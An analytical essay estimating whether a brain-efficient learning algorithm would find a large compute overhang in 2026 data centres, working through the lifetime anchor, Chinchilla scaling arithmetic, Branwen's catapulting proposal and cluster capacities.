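# What would happen if machine learning suddenly matched human sample efficiency while large computing clusters already existed

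## The scenario and the terms it depends on

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs acquire skills from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The best-known examples are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn mainly by predicting text and then go through further training. LLMs and similar models train on more data than any person could take in. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) finds in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that Waymo and Tesla needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times more data for their self-driving models, even when the teenager's sixteen years of ordinary experience of the physical world are counted. The brain may also use less computation, though this is harder to compare because nobody can directly measure how much arithmetic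 a brain does.

Suppose a researcher now found a learning algorithm about as efficient as the brain. A few decades ago, such a discovery would have had to wait for machines able to run it. Companies have since filled data centres with chips for their existing algorithms. In the third quarter of 2026 a single supplier, Broadcom, shipped chips with as much computing power as about 2 million Nvidia H100s, a common yardstick for AI hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If the new algorithm suited those chips, its owners could run it at a scale no brain has ever had. Some people expect AI would then jump far beyond human ability. Others expect efficiency to improve in stages, with developers using up the surplus computing power along the way. Forecasters call the transition from AI with modest effects to AI far beyond human ability a takeoff, which is sharp if it takes weeks or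 months and gradual if it takes years.

### Efficiency in data and efficiency in computation

Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Compute efficiency is how few arithmetic operations it needs to get there. Computer scientists count these operations in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on decimal numbers. A FLOP count is a total, while FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations per second. FLOP counts are so large that researchers compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

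Training is the computation that produces a model, and inference is the computation that runs it. Training happens once per model, but the computation needed for inference grows with the number of copies and how long each one runs.

The two efficiencies are connected because the computation used in training equals the amount of experience multiplied by the computation spent on each piece of it. A learner can therefore need a lot of data but little computation. For example, Ajeya Cotra (2020) calculates in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, went through 10,000 human lifetimes of play. Yet its training took only about 10^23 FLOP, roughly a tenth of what one human brain performs while growing up. This was possible because its network is small. Its training used about 10^10 FLOP for each second of play, some 100,000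 times less than the usual estimate for a second of brain activity. AlphaStar learned only one game, while a person learns much more, so the comparison is weak evidence about which is the better learner overall.

Conversely, developers can use more computation to improve sample efficiency. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021) notes that EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from little real play, used simulated frames to make up for the real ones it lacked. Enlarging the model also helps, but Patel calculates that the gain is limited for LLMs. He uses the scaling law that DeepMind published with its Chinchilla model, which predicts an LLM's error by adding a term for its size to a term for its quantity of training text. An infinitely large model would have no size term, but it would still need about a tenth as much text to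 reach the same total error. Patel estimates that humans are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than LLMs, and concludes that they are on a different scaling curve.

The scenario requires a brain-efficient learner, a hypothetical algorithm that reaches adult human competence from about a lifetime's data and computation. Human sample efficiency alone would not be enough. An algorithm that learned to drive in 20 hours, but used a million times more arithmetic for each of those hours than a brain does, might need more computing power than any available hardware could provide.

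### The lifetime anchor

The standard figure for a lifetime's computation comes from the report Cotra wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. She wanted to forecast when developers could afford to train transformative AI ("TAI"), meaning AI that would change the world economy about as thoroughly as industrialisation did, and she used biology to help estimate the cost. One of her reference points, the lifetime anchor, is the computation that a human brain performs from birth to adulthood.

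The derivation needs an estimate of the brain's speed, which Cotra took from her colleague Joe Carlsmith. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal, and a signal reaches each one 0.1 to 2 times a second. A fair central figure for the whole brain is 10^14 signals a second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of one signal. Taking 10, the middle of that range in orders of magnitude, gives 10^14 × 10 = 10^15 FLOP/s. Multiplying the low values instead gives 10^13 FLOP/s, and multiplying the high ones gives 2 × 10^17.

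Cotra then allowed about a billion seconds, or 32 years, for an infant to reach peak productivity:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP.

Counting only the first eighteen years of life would lower the estimate by less than half, which is small compared with the uncertainty about how fast the brain computes. In 2019 a developer could have bought 10^24 FLOP for about $10 million.

Cotra did not believe that $10 million would buy a transformative system. Even if a human lifetime was the right starting point, she put the median requirement a thousand times higher, at about 10^27 FLOP, though she admitted that the factor was somewhat arbitrary. One reason was that GPT-3, the LLM that OpenAI released in 2020, had trained on about as much text as a person could read in a hundred lifetimes. She also drew on a rough comparison in which human products typically cost a thousand to a hundred thousand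 times more to manufacture than their natural counterparts. Finally, babies may be born with expectations about faces, objects and language that a machine would first have to learn, using extra computation.

In her final forecast, Cotra gave the lifetime hypothesis a weight of about 5%, against 30% for the hypothesis she thought most likely, a network of roughly brain scale that learns from tasks lasting hours or days. She objected that, by the trends of 2020, a network as large as the brain should need vastly more than one lifetime of data. For the lifetime figure to hold, either a model far smaller than a brain would have to be enough, or researchers would have to beat those trends by an enormous margin within two to five years, and she knew of no plausible path to that.

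Cotra's economic objection was that if the lifetime figure were right, someone would probably have built a transformative system already. There was a substantial chance that a training run no bigger than AlphaStar's could have produced one, and a large chance that a run costing $30 million to $1 billion would have. Many companies could have afforded that, but none had such a system. Scott Alexander argued in a 2022 review on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the figure is barely above the compute GPT-3 took, so "we should have hit it by accident" on the way to GPT-4. Cotra therefore ruled out every requirement below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27, which removed about 30% of the lifetime hypothesis's probability before she assigned the weights.

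Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answered by assuming, explicitly for the sake of argument, that human intelligence rests on a learning algorithm quite unlike today's neural networks, that people could understand it, and that someone will eventually work it out before another kind of AI matches human intelligence. Under those assumptions, Cotra's data trends don't apply, because they describe a different kind of learner. The economic objection also fails, because companies cannot use an algorithm that nobody has discovered, however cheap it would be to run.

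Byrnes also rejected the thousandfold mark-up, arguing that it counts the same handicap twice. Carlsmith's figure describes what a computer would need to imitate neurons, so it already includes silicon's inefficiency relative to biology. Byrnes made the same point with electricity. At the chip efficiency he first assumed, a machine performing 10^15 FLOP/s would draw 200 kilowatts, ten thousand times the brain's 20 watts, and nobody would then multiply by another thousand because human artefacts are generally worse than natural ones. (A commenter replied that modern AI chips draw far less than 200 kilowatts for this work, but the argument does not depend on the figure.) Byrnes expected the true requirement to fall below 10^24 FLOP once engineers had spent a few years improving the code. For example, some circuits of about 30 neurons only send a wave of activity round in a loop, and a programmer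 can get the same output from one line that computes a sine. He thought it plausible, meaning a probability above roughly 25%, that training would cost less than $10 million.

I find that a good deal of this quarrel dissolves on inspection.

Cotra's 5% is the probability that the methods of 2020, with a few more years of work, could train a transformative system with that little computation. Byrnes asks how much computation training would take after a discovery that Cotra's method sets aside, and he concedes that "disagree" may be the wrong word. The absence of such a system in 2020 is good evidence that no company had the algorithm and some evidence that the algorithm is hard to find, but it is not evidence about how much computation the algorithm would need. Byrnes does not answer the objection about inborn knowledge. If evolution supplied a large part of what a child appears to learn,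 a lifetime's computation understates what a machine starting from nothing would need. For a learner as efficient as the brain, 10^24 FLOP is a reasonable central estimate, with a margin of at least an order of magnitude either way.

Events since 2020 are evidence about how likely the discovery is. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander judges that most of Cotra's framework held up well. Her main error, he says, was expecting algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, when the real rate was nearer 200%. He also finds that the field had not shifted to a fundamentally different kind of AI by early 2026. The algorithm Byrnes imagined had not appeared, and AI had advanced a long way without it.

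### Three meanings of "overhang"

Writers call the surplus of hardware an overhang, but they use the word for different things. *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports several definitions that its author got from friends. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post argues that this definition is useless unless it specifies the methods, because good enough methods would need very little hardware.

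*Hardware overhang*, an entry by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, defines the term in relation to running AI. An overhang exists if, by the time someone develops the software for a powerful AI system, there is enough hardware to run many copies of it. Many copies would then be running almost immediately. Without an overhang, the first powerful systems would be expensive and would stay rare.

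LessWrong's reference entry describes a situation in which new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did. For example, hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* reports that the modern chess program Stockfish, running on a 1994 personal computer, plays at the level of Deep Blue, the supercomputer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Personal computers were therefore capable of world-class chess for years before good enough programs existed. This example concerns playing chess rather than learning it, and the better programs came out over many years, so it shows that a surplus of computing power can exist, but not that it will ever be put to use all at once.

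"Overhang" has another meaning in the debate over pausing AI development. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines it as how much leading laboratories could quickly improve their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and were free to, chiefly by scaling up training. Chips would keep improving during a pause, so the laboratories could make rapid progress once it ended, even without new algorithms.

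The scenario of a brain-efficient learner depends on a compute overhang. From here on, that term has LessWrong's meaning, applied to training. It refers to existing hardware that a new algorithm could immediately use far more productively than current algorithms do. Such an overhang leads to the surplus of copies that AI Impacts describes. For example, a cluster that performs 10^24 FLOP in a day, enough to put a brain-efficient learner through a lifetime's computation, runs at 10^24 FLOP divided by 86,400 seconds, or about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. If the finished model runs on the brain's 10^15 FLOP/s, the same cluster can then run nearly 12,000 copies at human speed. A surplus of copies does not imply a compute overhang, however. A model that takes a great deal of compute to train and little to run also leaves its owner with room for thousands of copies, and LLMs have been in that position for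 years without any brain-efficient algorithm.

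## How far machines are from human sample efficiency, and whether closing the gap would save computation

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person has heard and read about 200 million words by adulthood, assuming about 2,000 words an hour from birth. Developers train the largest LLMs on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Patel calls the difference close to a millionfold, which fits the largest training runs. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, the difference is 50,000-fold.

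People also pick up later skills, such as driving in Patel's example, from very little practice. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while companies have collected millions of hours of demonstrations and still cannot train a robotics model to do complex, open-ended tasks. For office work, AI companies pay hundreds of specialists per skill to write sample solutions and marking schemes. During training, a model may attempt each exercise hundreds or thousands of times, while a student would do a textbook problem once or twice.

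### How much of the gap is real

Patel accepts that counting sight, hearing and the other senses as well as words would raise a child's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which cuts the gap to roughly a thousandfold. Some people count the raw signals that the senses send to the brain, which can make a child's data rival an LLM's. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, rejects the raw count in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2026) because most of the signal is predictable. For example, someone who sits in a room looking at a screen receives a huge number of bits but learns almost nothing from them.

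Both writers also note that blind people and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, and Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. This is good evidence that neither sight nor hearing supplies most of what makes people intelligent. It is weaker evidence that a child could develop normal intelligence from words alone, because a blind child still hears and touches things and a deaf child still sees.

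Another objection is that evolution did most of the training in advance, so a newborn is comparable to an LLM that has already been trained. Patel replies that the genome is too small to store an adult's neural connections. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while the parameters of a leading LLM (the adjustable numbers that training sets) fill terabytes. (At two bits per letter of DNA, the genome is nearer 0.75 gigabytes, which strengthens his argument.) Patel thinks evolution found good settings and goals for the learning process, but that the learning itself still happens within a lifetime.

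The size argument rules out an inherited finished model, but a small head start can still save a lot of data. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey et al., 2018) tested how much people rely on prior knowledge. Players finished a simple platform game in under two minutes, but took more than 20 when the researchers disguised the objects so that players could not recognize them by sight. Some of that knowledge is learned in childhood and some is perhaps inherited, and the experiment cannot separate the two. The difference matters for machines because a researcher could write the inherited part into a program only if it is compact.

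Machines also do better when the comparison is fairer. Branwen lists cases in which neural networks learn from small amounts of data about as well as people or animals. Researchers have trained models on child-sized collections of text, compared a network with newly hatched chicks raised in virtual reality, and had an LLM learn an unfamiliar language from a book. He also notes that even a poor LLM of 2024 knew far more than any individual, so part of the trillions of tokens goes toward breadth that no person has. The driving comparison is flawed because it sets a small network against the very large human brain. A self-driving network has to fit on the car's computer, and small networks need more data than large ones.

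Patel's best reply concerns learning after general training. An educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors, but an LLM that has read most of the web still needs thousands of exercises for each new skill. Neither evolution nor a child's sensory experience explains this difference. The LLM that learned a language from a book is a partial counterexample, but it relied on having the book in its input, and its parameters did not change. The gap is therefore clearest for skills that a model has to keep in its parameters.

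### Why larger models would not close it

Larger models learn more from each token, and the brain is larger than any LLM. Patel compares the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses with about 5 trillion parameters in a leading model. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, a model twenty times larger would match the brain's size and perhaps its sample efficiency.

The Chinchilla scaling law gives a way to check. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. They measured each model's loss, which is high when the model predicts the next token badly, and fitted this formula:

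L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the errors from limited model size and limited data. The fit gave α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Training costs about 6 × N × D FLOP. A developer with a fixed budget who makes the model 1% larger must therefore use 1% less text. At the best split, the gain from the extra size exactly cancels the harm from the missing text:

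α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is then β/α, or 0.82, times the data term. Now let the model grow without limit. The size term disappears, and the data term can rise to 1.82 times its old value before the loss is back where it started. Because the data term changes only slowly with D, the amount of text can shrink a good deal in the process:

(1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

An infinitely large model would thus need 8.5 times less text to reach the same loss, a factor Patel rounds to ten. This factor depends only on the exponents, because the constants A, B and E cancel.

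Those exponents were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published chart and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their fit gave α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, which makes the saving 2.05^(1/0.3658), or about 7.1 times. A smaller β would raise the saving, but only towards a limit of e^(1/α), which is about 19 times when α is 0.34. An infinitely large model could give a thousandfold saving only if α were below 0.15, less than half of what both teams measured.

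The derivation assumes that developers split their compute budget optimally between model size and training text, but many do not. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) note in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that developers who want a model that is cheap to run may train it on 2,000 tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way has a large size term, so the formula implies that an infinitely large model could match it with about 60 times less text, or 175 times less with the replication's constants. This saving is bigger, but still far smaller than the gap between the number of words that models and humans learn from.

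The extrapolation also goes far beyond the tested range. A model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses, reading 200 million tokens, would have 500,000 parameters for each token. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the original advice on how to split a compute budget between model size and training data, but this doesn't show that the formula can predict a model's loss so far outside that range. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula predicts large training runs poorly from small ones, with errors that grow with the distance extrapolated.

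The known errors suggest that the formula underestimates the loss of oversized models. Besiroglu and colleagues left out the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter because the formula fitted them badly, and some of the larger models among these had losses up to 70% above those of models with similar budgets. Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens, which is also Patel's figure for the words a person encounters in childhood. With standard methods, their model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million, because it had begun to memorise its training text and so predicted new text less well.

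Training repeatedly on the same text helps a little. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Muennighoff and colleagues that up to four passes over a text are worth almost as much as fresh text, but that the gains then fall off quickly. Even if this gain multiplied fully with the saving from infinite size, the total saving would be about 34-fold.

For current training methods, the arithmetic supports Patel's view that humans are on a different scaling curve. But the derivation holds the loss fixed, and loss is a poor measure of human ability. Branwen points out that even GPT-2, a small LLM from 2019, may already predict text better than people do. A learner with human judgement could therefore have a higher loss than today's LLMs, and nobody knows how much data an LLM-like system would need to reach human-like competence.

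### Paying for data with computation

Better training methods can save data without a new kind of learner. Kim and colleagues raised weight decay, a penalty that discourages memorising by keeping a network's parameters small, to as much as 30 times its usual strength. Performance then kept improving as models grew, even with 140 times as many parameters per token as under the Chinchilla rule. They also trained several networks separately and averaged their predictions, forming an ensemble. They estimate that, with unlimited computation, the standard method would need 5.17 times more text to match their best method. On mathematical text, an ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens beat a standard run on 73 billion.

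qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports a tenfold saving. Ten models with 1.8 billion parameters each, trained on 100 million tokens, matched a standard model trained on a billion. If the standard model had 20 tokens per parameter, it had 50 million parameters, and its training cost was

6 × (5 × 10^7) × 10^9 = 3 × 10^17 FLOP.

The ensemble's cost for a single pass over its text was

6 × (1.8 × 10^10) × 10^8 ≈ 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP.

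The tenfold saving in data therefore required at least 36 times more computation, and more still if the models read the text several times. Most of the extra computation is for training. Kim and colleagues found that a single network could learn to imitate an ensemble of eight and keep 83% of the improvement, so the final model need not take much computation to run.

The same trade could apply at the size of a brain. Suppose a model has 10^14 parameters, one for each synapse, and reaches adult competence from 2 × 10^8 tokens. One pass over the text would cost

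6 × 10^14 × (2 × 10^8) = 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP,

which is about an eighth of the lifetime anchor of 10^24 FLOP. If the model had to go over everything a thousand times, the cost would be 1.2 × 10^26. Branwen notes that, on many readings of the neuroscience, a synapse is worth thousands of parameters rather than one, and that would raise the cost again. For comparison, the table includes an LLM of the size Patel describes.

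| Learner | Training cost (FLOP) | Multiple of the lifetime anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 parameters, 200 million tokens, one pass | 1.2 × 10^23 | 0.12 |
| The same model, 1,000 passes | 1.2 × 10^26 | 120 |
| 1,000 parameters per synapse, 1,000 passes | 1.2 × 10^29 | 120,000 |
| LLM with 5 × 10^12 parameters, 10^13 to 10^14 tokens | 3 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^27 | 300 to 3,000 |

The table's figure for the LLM is on the high side, because many LLMs use only some of their parameters for each token. The three brain-sized learners are equally sample-efficient, but they need anywhere from thousands of times less computation than the LLM to at least 40 times more. The lifetime anchor allows only about eight passes through the data with one parameter per synapse.

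MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that LLMs learn "very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than humans", measured in computation. They suppose that GPT-6 would train on 10^29 FLOP and be as capable as a person, and divide that figure by the lifetime anchor. The estimate is therefore a projection that depends on how much computation a human-level LLM would need. It also doesn't measure the gap in data, so it cannot show whether one discovery would close both gaps.

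### Three kinds of discovery

A discovery might let a learner reach a given skill with fewer examples but as much arithmetic as before or more, as with the ensembles. This could transform robotics, where companies are short of examples, and could put idle chips to use. It would not create a compute overhang in training, because each skill would still take at least as many operations to learn as it does now.

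A discovery might instead save computation but not data. Chinchilla is a modest example. Hoffmann and colleagues trained it with the same amount of computation as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but made it a quarter of the size and used more than four times as much text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. A much larger saving of this kind would create an overhang, since existing clusters could suddenly train far better models. But their owners would still have to find enough text. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the web grows by about 3% a year, while the computation used to train LLMs on text grows fourfold a year.

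A learner as efficient as the brain would save both data and computation. A cluster could train it on a lifetime's experience and have most of its capacity left over, so a shortage of data could not easily hold back the resulting overhang. Whether such a learner is possible depends on how little the brain computes, as well as how little data people need.

### Catapulting, a proposal for saving both

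Branwen's essay is one of the few attempts to explain how a network might save both data and computation. It begins with grokking, which researchers first saw in small networks learning arithmetic. Such a network quickly memorises its training examples but fails on nearly all new ones. With much longer training, it sometimes learns to solve those too. Branwen argues that memorising is the solution a network reaches most easily, but that it is fragile. Weight decay keeps shrinking the parameters that hold the memorised answers, and random noise in training eventually pushes the network to a simpler rule that works for every example. Many parameter settings express that rule, so further noise rarely dislodges the network from it.

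He thinks that brains do something similar, and he proposes a recipe for LLMs:

- The network should have more than 10 trillion parameters and possibly more than 100 trillion, because a very large network has smooth routes from one solution to another, where a smaller one would get stuck.
- The training text should be small, about 100 million words, and its editors should filter it heavily for quality and variety.
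- The learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters, should swing repeatedly between high and low. High rates throw ("catapult") the network out of its current solution, and low rates let it settle into a better one.

Branwen expects such a model to forget most of what it reads, to score badly until late in its training, and then to generalise much as people do. He sees the same pattern in children, who forget their early years and develop in spurts.

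Branwen claims that this route would be efficient in both data and computation. The recipe uses little data by design, but its computation depends on the number of passes over that data. With 100 trillion parameters and 100 million words, one pass takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, so 17 passes would reach the lifetime anchor. In the small experiments, grokking appeared only long after the network had memorised its examples, and Branwen considers training for that long impossibly expensive for a full-sized LLM. High learning rates are supposed to shorten the training, but nobody has shown that they can cut it to a few dozen passes.

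Today's clusters might also be poorly suited to the method. Branwen expects catapulting to need many steps that must run one after another. Adding chips would then do little to speed up a single training run, though a company could use its surplus chips to train many such models in parallel. He thinks chips that complete each step very quickly would become more valuable.

No direct test of the hypothesis exists. Branwen writes that there is essentially no research on LLMs with more than 10 trillion parameters, or on swinging learning rates in large LLMs. He cites Kim and colleagues and qlabs.sh as consistent with his view, since both found that oversized models and strong penalties against memorising reduce the amount of data needed. But in Kim and colleagues' experiments, loss levelled off smoothly as models grew, with no sign of a sudden jump. Their fitted curve implies that enlarging the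 1.4-billion-parameter model without limit would lower its loss by only about 0.04.

Branwen could point out that those models were some 70,000 times smaller than the one he has in mind, and that their learning rate fell once and did not rise again. He also argues that average scores reward memorising common cases and hide progress on hard ones. All of this may be right, but a failed training run cannot easily refute a theory that predicts poor results until late in training.

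Branwen's proposed test on arithmetic avoids much of that difficulty. A researcher would set aside the hardest 0.1% of arithmetic problems, train small LLMs both in the ordinary way and by catapulting, and compare how quickly errors on the hard problems fall as training increases. The catapulted models could be worse at every size tested and still support the hypothesis if their errors fall faster. If the errors fall at the same rate, catapulting offers no route to human efficiency on arithmetic, which Branwen chose as the easiest place to find one.

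## How many human lifetimes of computation today's clusters hold

The size of a compute overhang follows from a short formula:

lifetimes = (chips × FLOP/s per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds) / lifetime anchor

Chips fall short of their advertised speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data from their own memory or from other chips. A large LLM training run might reach 35% of that speed, and the calculations here assume that share. The chip counts are fairly well known, but the brain's speed is much less certain, so the number of lifetimes needs a wide range.

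### One cluster, for an hour and for 90 days

By computing power, the largest AI data centre in late 2026 is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) combines satellite images with a stock-market filing by SpaceX, which lists 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, 110,000 GB300s and a further 220,000 or more GB300s. Together these 440,000 chips can perform about 2.2 × 10^21 operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Developers usually train on 16-bit numbers, which these chips process at half that rate, or 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip. In one hour, the cluster could perform

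440,000 × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.35 × 3,600 / 10^24 ≈ 1.4 lifetimes.

A run of 90 days lasts about 7.8 million seconds, which gives roughly 3,000 lifetimes.

Other companies have clusters of similar size. Stargate Abilene, a Texas cluster that OpenAI uses, held 302,400 of Nvidia's B300 chips in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026). By the same formula, it could perform about 2,100 human lifetimes of computation in 90 days.

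These estimates could be somewhat off. A separate count by Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents instead of 1,112,000, which would raise the cluster's figures by a third. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Errors of this size hardly matter when the result is in the thousands.

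A whole data centre rarely works on one model, so actual training runs are a useful check. The website *Power & grid demand* republishes Epoch AI's list of the largest runs. Grok 4, an LLM from Elon Musk's xAI, is at the top with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 lifetimes of computation. Colossus 2 could repeat that run in about 15 days. Newer models may have used more, but laboratories seldom publish the figure.

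Even a learner that needed 3,000 times as much computation as a brain could finish its training on Colossus 2 in 90 days. Cotra multiplied the lifetime anchor by 1,000, and at that multiple the cluster could complete three training runs in the same time.

### How much depends on the speed of the brain

Carlsmith's range for the whole brain is 10^13 to about 10^17 FLOP/s. Byrnes argues for a lower figure in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He puts the number of synapses at 10^14 rather than 10^15, because the higher number rests partly on an unexplained figure in a talk and on a calculation that assumes every neuron has the thousands of synapses typical of one large type. He also thinks that a typical synapse receives a signal about once every ten seconds and that one FLOP per signal is enough.

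Byrnes would cut the figure by perhaps another factor of 100 for the saving he illustrated with the looping neurons and the sine. A second illustration is the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 that ran at about 3 megahertz. Imitating it perfectly took a computer a thousand times faster, while looser imitations ran the same games on ordinary 25-megahertz machines. Byrnes admits that he gives no justification for the factor of 100, and the console example doesn't provide one. He settles on 10^14 FLOP/s, which he calls a very conservative upper bound.

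The table repeats the calculation for each figure, assuming a billion seconds of life.

| Brain speed (FLOP/s) | One lifetime (FLOP) | Lifetimes in one hour of Colossus 2 | Lifetimes in 90 days of Colossus 2 | Lifetimes in Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (Carlsmith, low) | 10^22 | 140 | 300,000 | 50,000 |
| 10^14 (Byrnes) | 10^23 | 14 | 30,000 | 5,000 |
| 10^15 (central) | 10^24 | 1.4 | 3,000 | 500 |
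| 10^17 (Carlsmith, high) | 10^26 | 0.014 | 30 | 5 |

Over a 90-day run, a cluster performs between three and a half and five and a half orders of magnitude more computation than a human lifetime, if the lifetime figure is at or below the central estimate. In that range, people who believe in an overhang are right when they say, as they often do, that clusters exceed a lifetime by many orders of magnitude. The claim is false at the highest estimate, where the run holds only thirty lifetimes, a surplus of one and a half orders of magnitude. An algorithm only slightly worse than the brain would use up that surplus.

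The top figure is unlikely, since it requires the highest estimates for synapses, firing rate and FLOP per signal all at once, but some people expect numbers that high. Byrnes cites 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, whose median estimate was that running a human-level AI would take 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after the first demonstration of one. If each learner needed a billion seconds of learning at that speed, Colossus 2 could train only ten in 90 days. Byrnes thinks the forecast is too high by at least three and a half orders of magnitude. He suspects the forecasters assumed AI would reach human level without important new algorithms, whereas this scenario includes one.

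Clusters are also growing fast enough that uncertainty about the brain's speed matters less over time. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a pace of about tenfold every two years. If the brain is ten times faster than the central figure, the largest cluster would reach the same number of lifetimes about two years later at that pace.

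### What one lifetime costs

Cotra estimated that 10^24 FLOP cost about $10 million in 2019. Colossus 2 cost $35.8 billion to build, or about $1 million an hour over four years of use. At that rate, a lifetime of computation costs the owner roughly $740,000 before electricity and staff.

Renting costs much more, because there are too few chips to meet demand. Brett Winton of ARK Investment Management put recent contracts above $50 billion per gigawatt, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, NVDA Jump Overnight*. This is presumably a yearly rate, since SpaceX's finance chief said that new data centres pay for themselves in less than a year. At that rate, the 946 megawatts of computing equipment in Colossus 2 would earn $47 billion a year, or $5.4 million an hour, and a lifetime would cost a customer about $4 million. The shortage affects old hardware too. Musk said that H100s now rent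 for more than they did when new.

Renting enough computing power for one human lifetime would cost about $40,000 if the brain runs at 10^13 FLOP/s, and $400 million if it runs at 10^17 FLOP/s. Developing the algorithm would cost more than one lifetime of computation, because researchers would also have to pay for failed attempts. At the central estimate, a well-funded start-up could still afford several full attempts.

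### Chips that are already busy

There are few spare chips, and critics argue that there is no overhang because companies already use every chip they have. Asianet Newsable reports that SpaceX tried to move some of its inference to other companies' chips to make room for training, but found none available, from the newest GB300s to old H100s. Some capacity still goes unused. Data centres typically draw only 60–80% of the power they could, partly because of idle time and maintenance, according to Epoch AI, but filling all of those gaps would less than double the work done.

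The objection is mistaken because a compute overhang does not require idle chips. In hippke's chess example, the personal computers of 1994 had enough computing power for world-class play even while their owners were using them to write letters. Similarly, the chips that trained Grok 4 were fully busy, but they used 500 human lifetimes of computation to train one LLM, while a learner as efficient as the brain would have needed only one lifetime.

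The objection does show that using the overhang would be expensive, because the chips would have to stop their current work. Taking all of Colossus 2 for 90 days would mean giving up nearly $12 billion in rent at the prices above and cutting off service to customers. An owner would want strong evidence before doing that.

A first test would need only a small part of a large cluster. One per cent of Colossus 2, about 4,400 chips, could perform a human lifetime of computation in three days, and a laboratory could free that many chips by postponing other experiments. Stopping one program and starting another takes hours at most, but engineers might need weeks or months to make a new algorithm run well on hundreds of thousands of chips. If the first results were convincing, a company could plausibly move much of its computing power to the new algorithm within a few months.

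The company that controls the chips often doesn't own them. Anthropic and Cursor, which makes programming tools, both use Colossus 2 alongside SpaceXAI. A company renting chips can change what it runs on them overnight, while the owner has to wait for the contract to end. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power on long-term contracts, so it could reassign a large number of chips it doesn't own. SpaceX prefers short contracts and could take its chips back sooner.

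A start-up that found the algorithm would be in a worse position, because it could rent enough chips for a few lifetimes of computation but could not quickly get a whole cluster in a market this tight. To use the overhang, it would probably have to sell the algorithm or partner with a company that already has chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's total was above 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, so there would be several possible partners.

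### Memory and the links between chips

The formula counts only arithmetic, which may be the easiest part of the brain's computation to match. Each synapse in the brain both stores information and takes part in computation, while a computer chip keeps most of its data in separate memory and has to fetch it before each calculation. In a passage that Byrnes quotes, Jacob Cannell, another writer on AI, notes that chips of around 2022 could perform up to 10^15 low-precision operations a second but could fetch only about 10^12 bytes a second from memory. That is about a thousand operations per byte, while the brain's ratio is close to one.

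Suppose a brain-like learner fetches one byte for each signal and performs 10 FLOP with it, as in the central estimate of the brain's speed. A chip with Cannell's ratio would then reach only 1% of its peak speed and spend the rest of the time waiting for memory. In 90 days, the cluster would complete fewer than 90 lifetimes of computation instead of 3,000.

LLM developers largely avoid this problem by having the chip fetch a parameter once and use it on many examples at the same time. This might not work for a learner that changed after every experience, as people seem to, because the chip would have to update the parameters before processing the next example.

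In Byrnes's account, Cannell also argued that training a human-level AI would take about 1,000 graphics chips (GPUs) because of the memory it needs, even if one GPU could do the arithmetic. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses needs one byte, the total is 100 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of about 350 Nvidia B300 chips.

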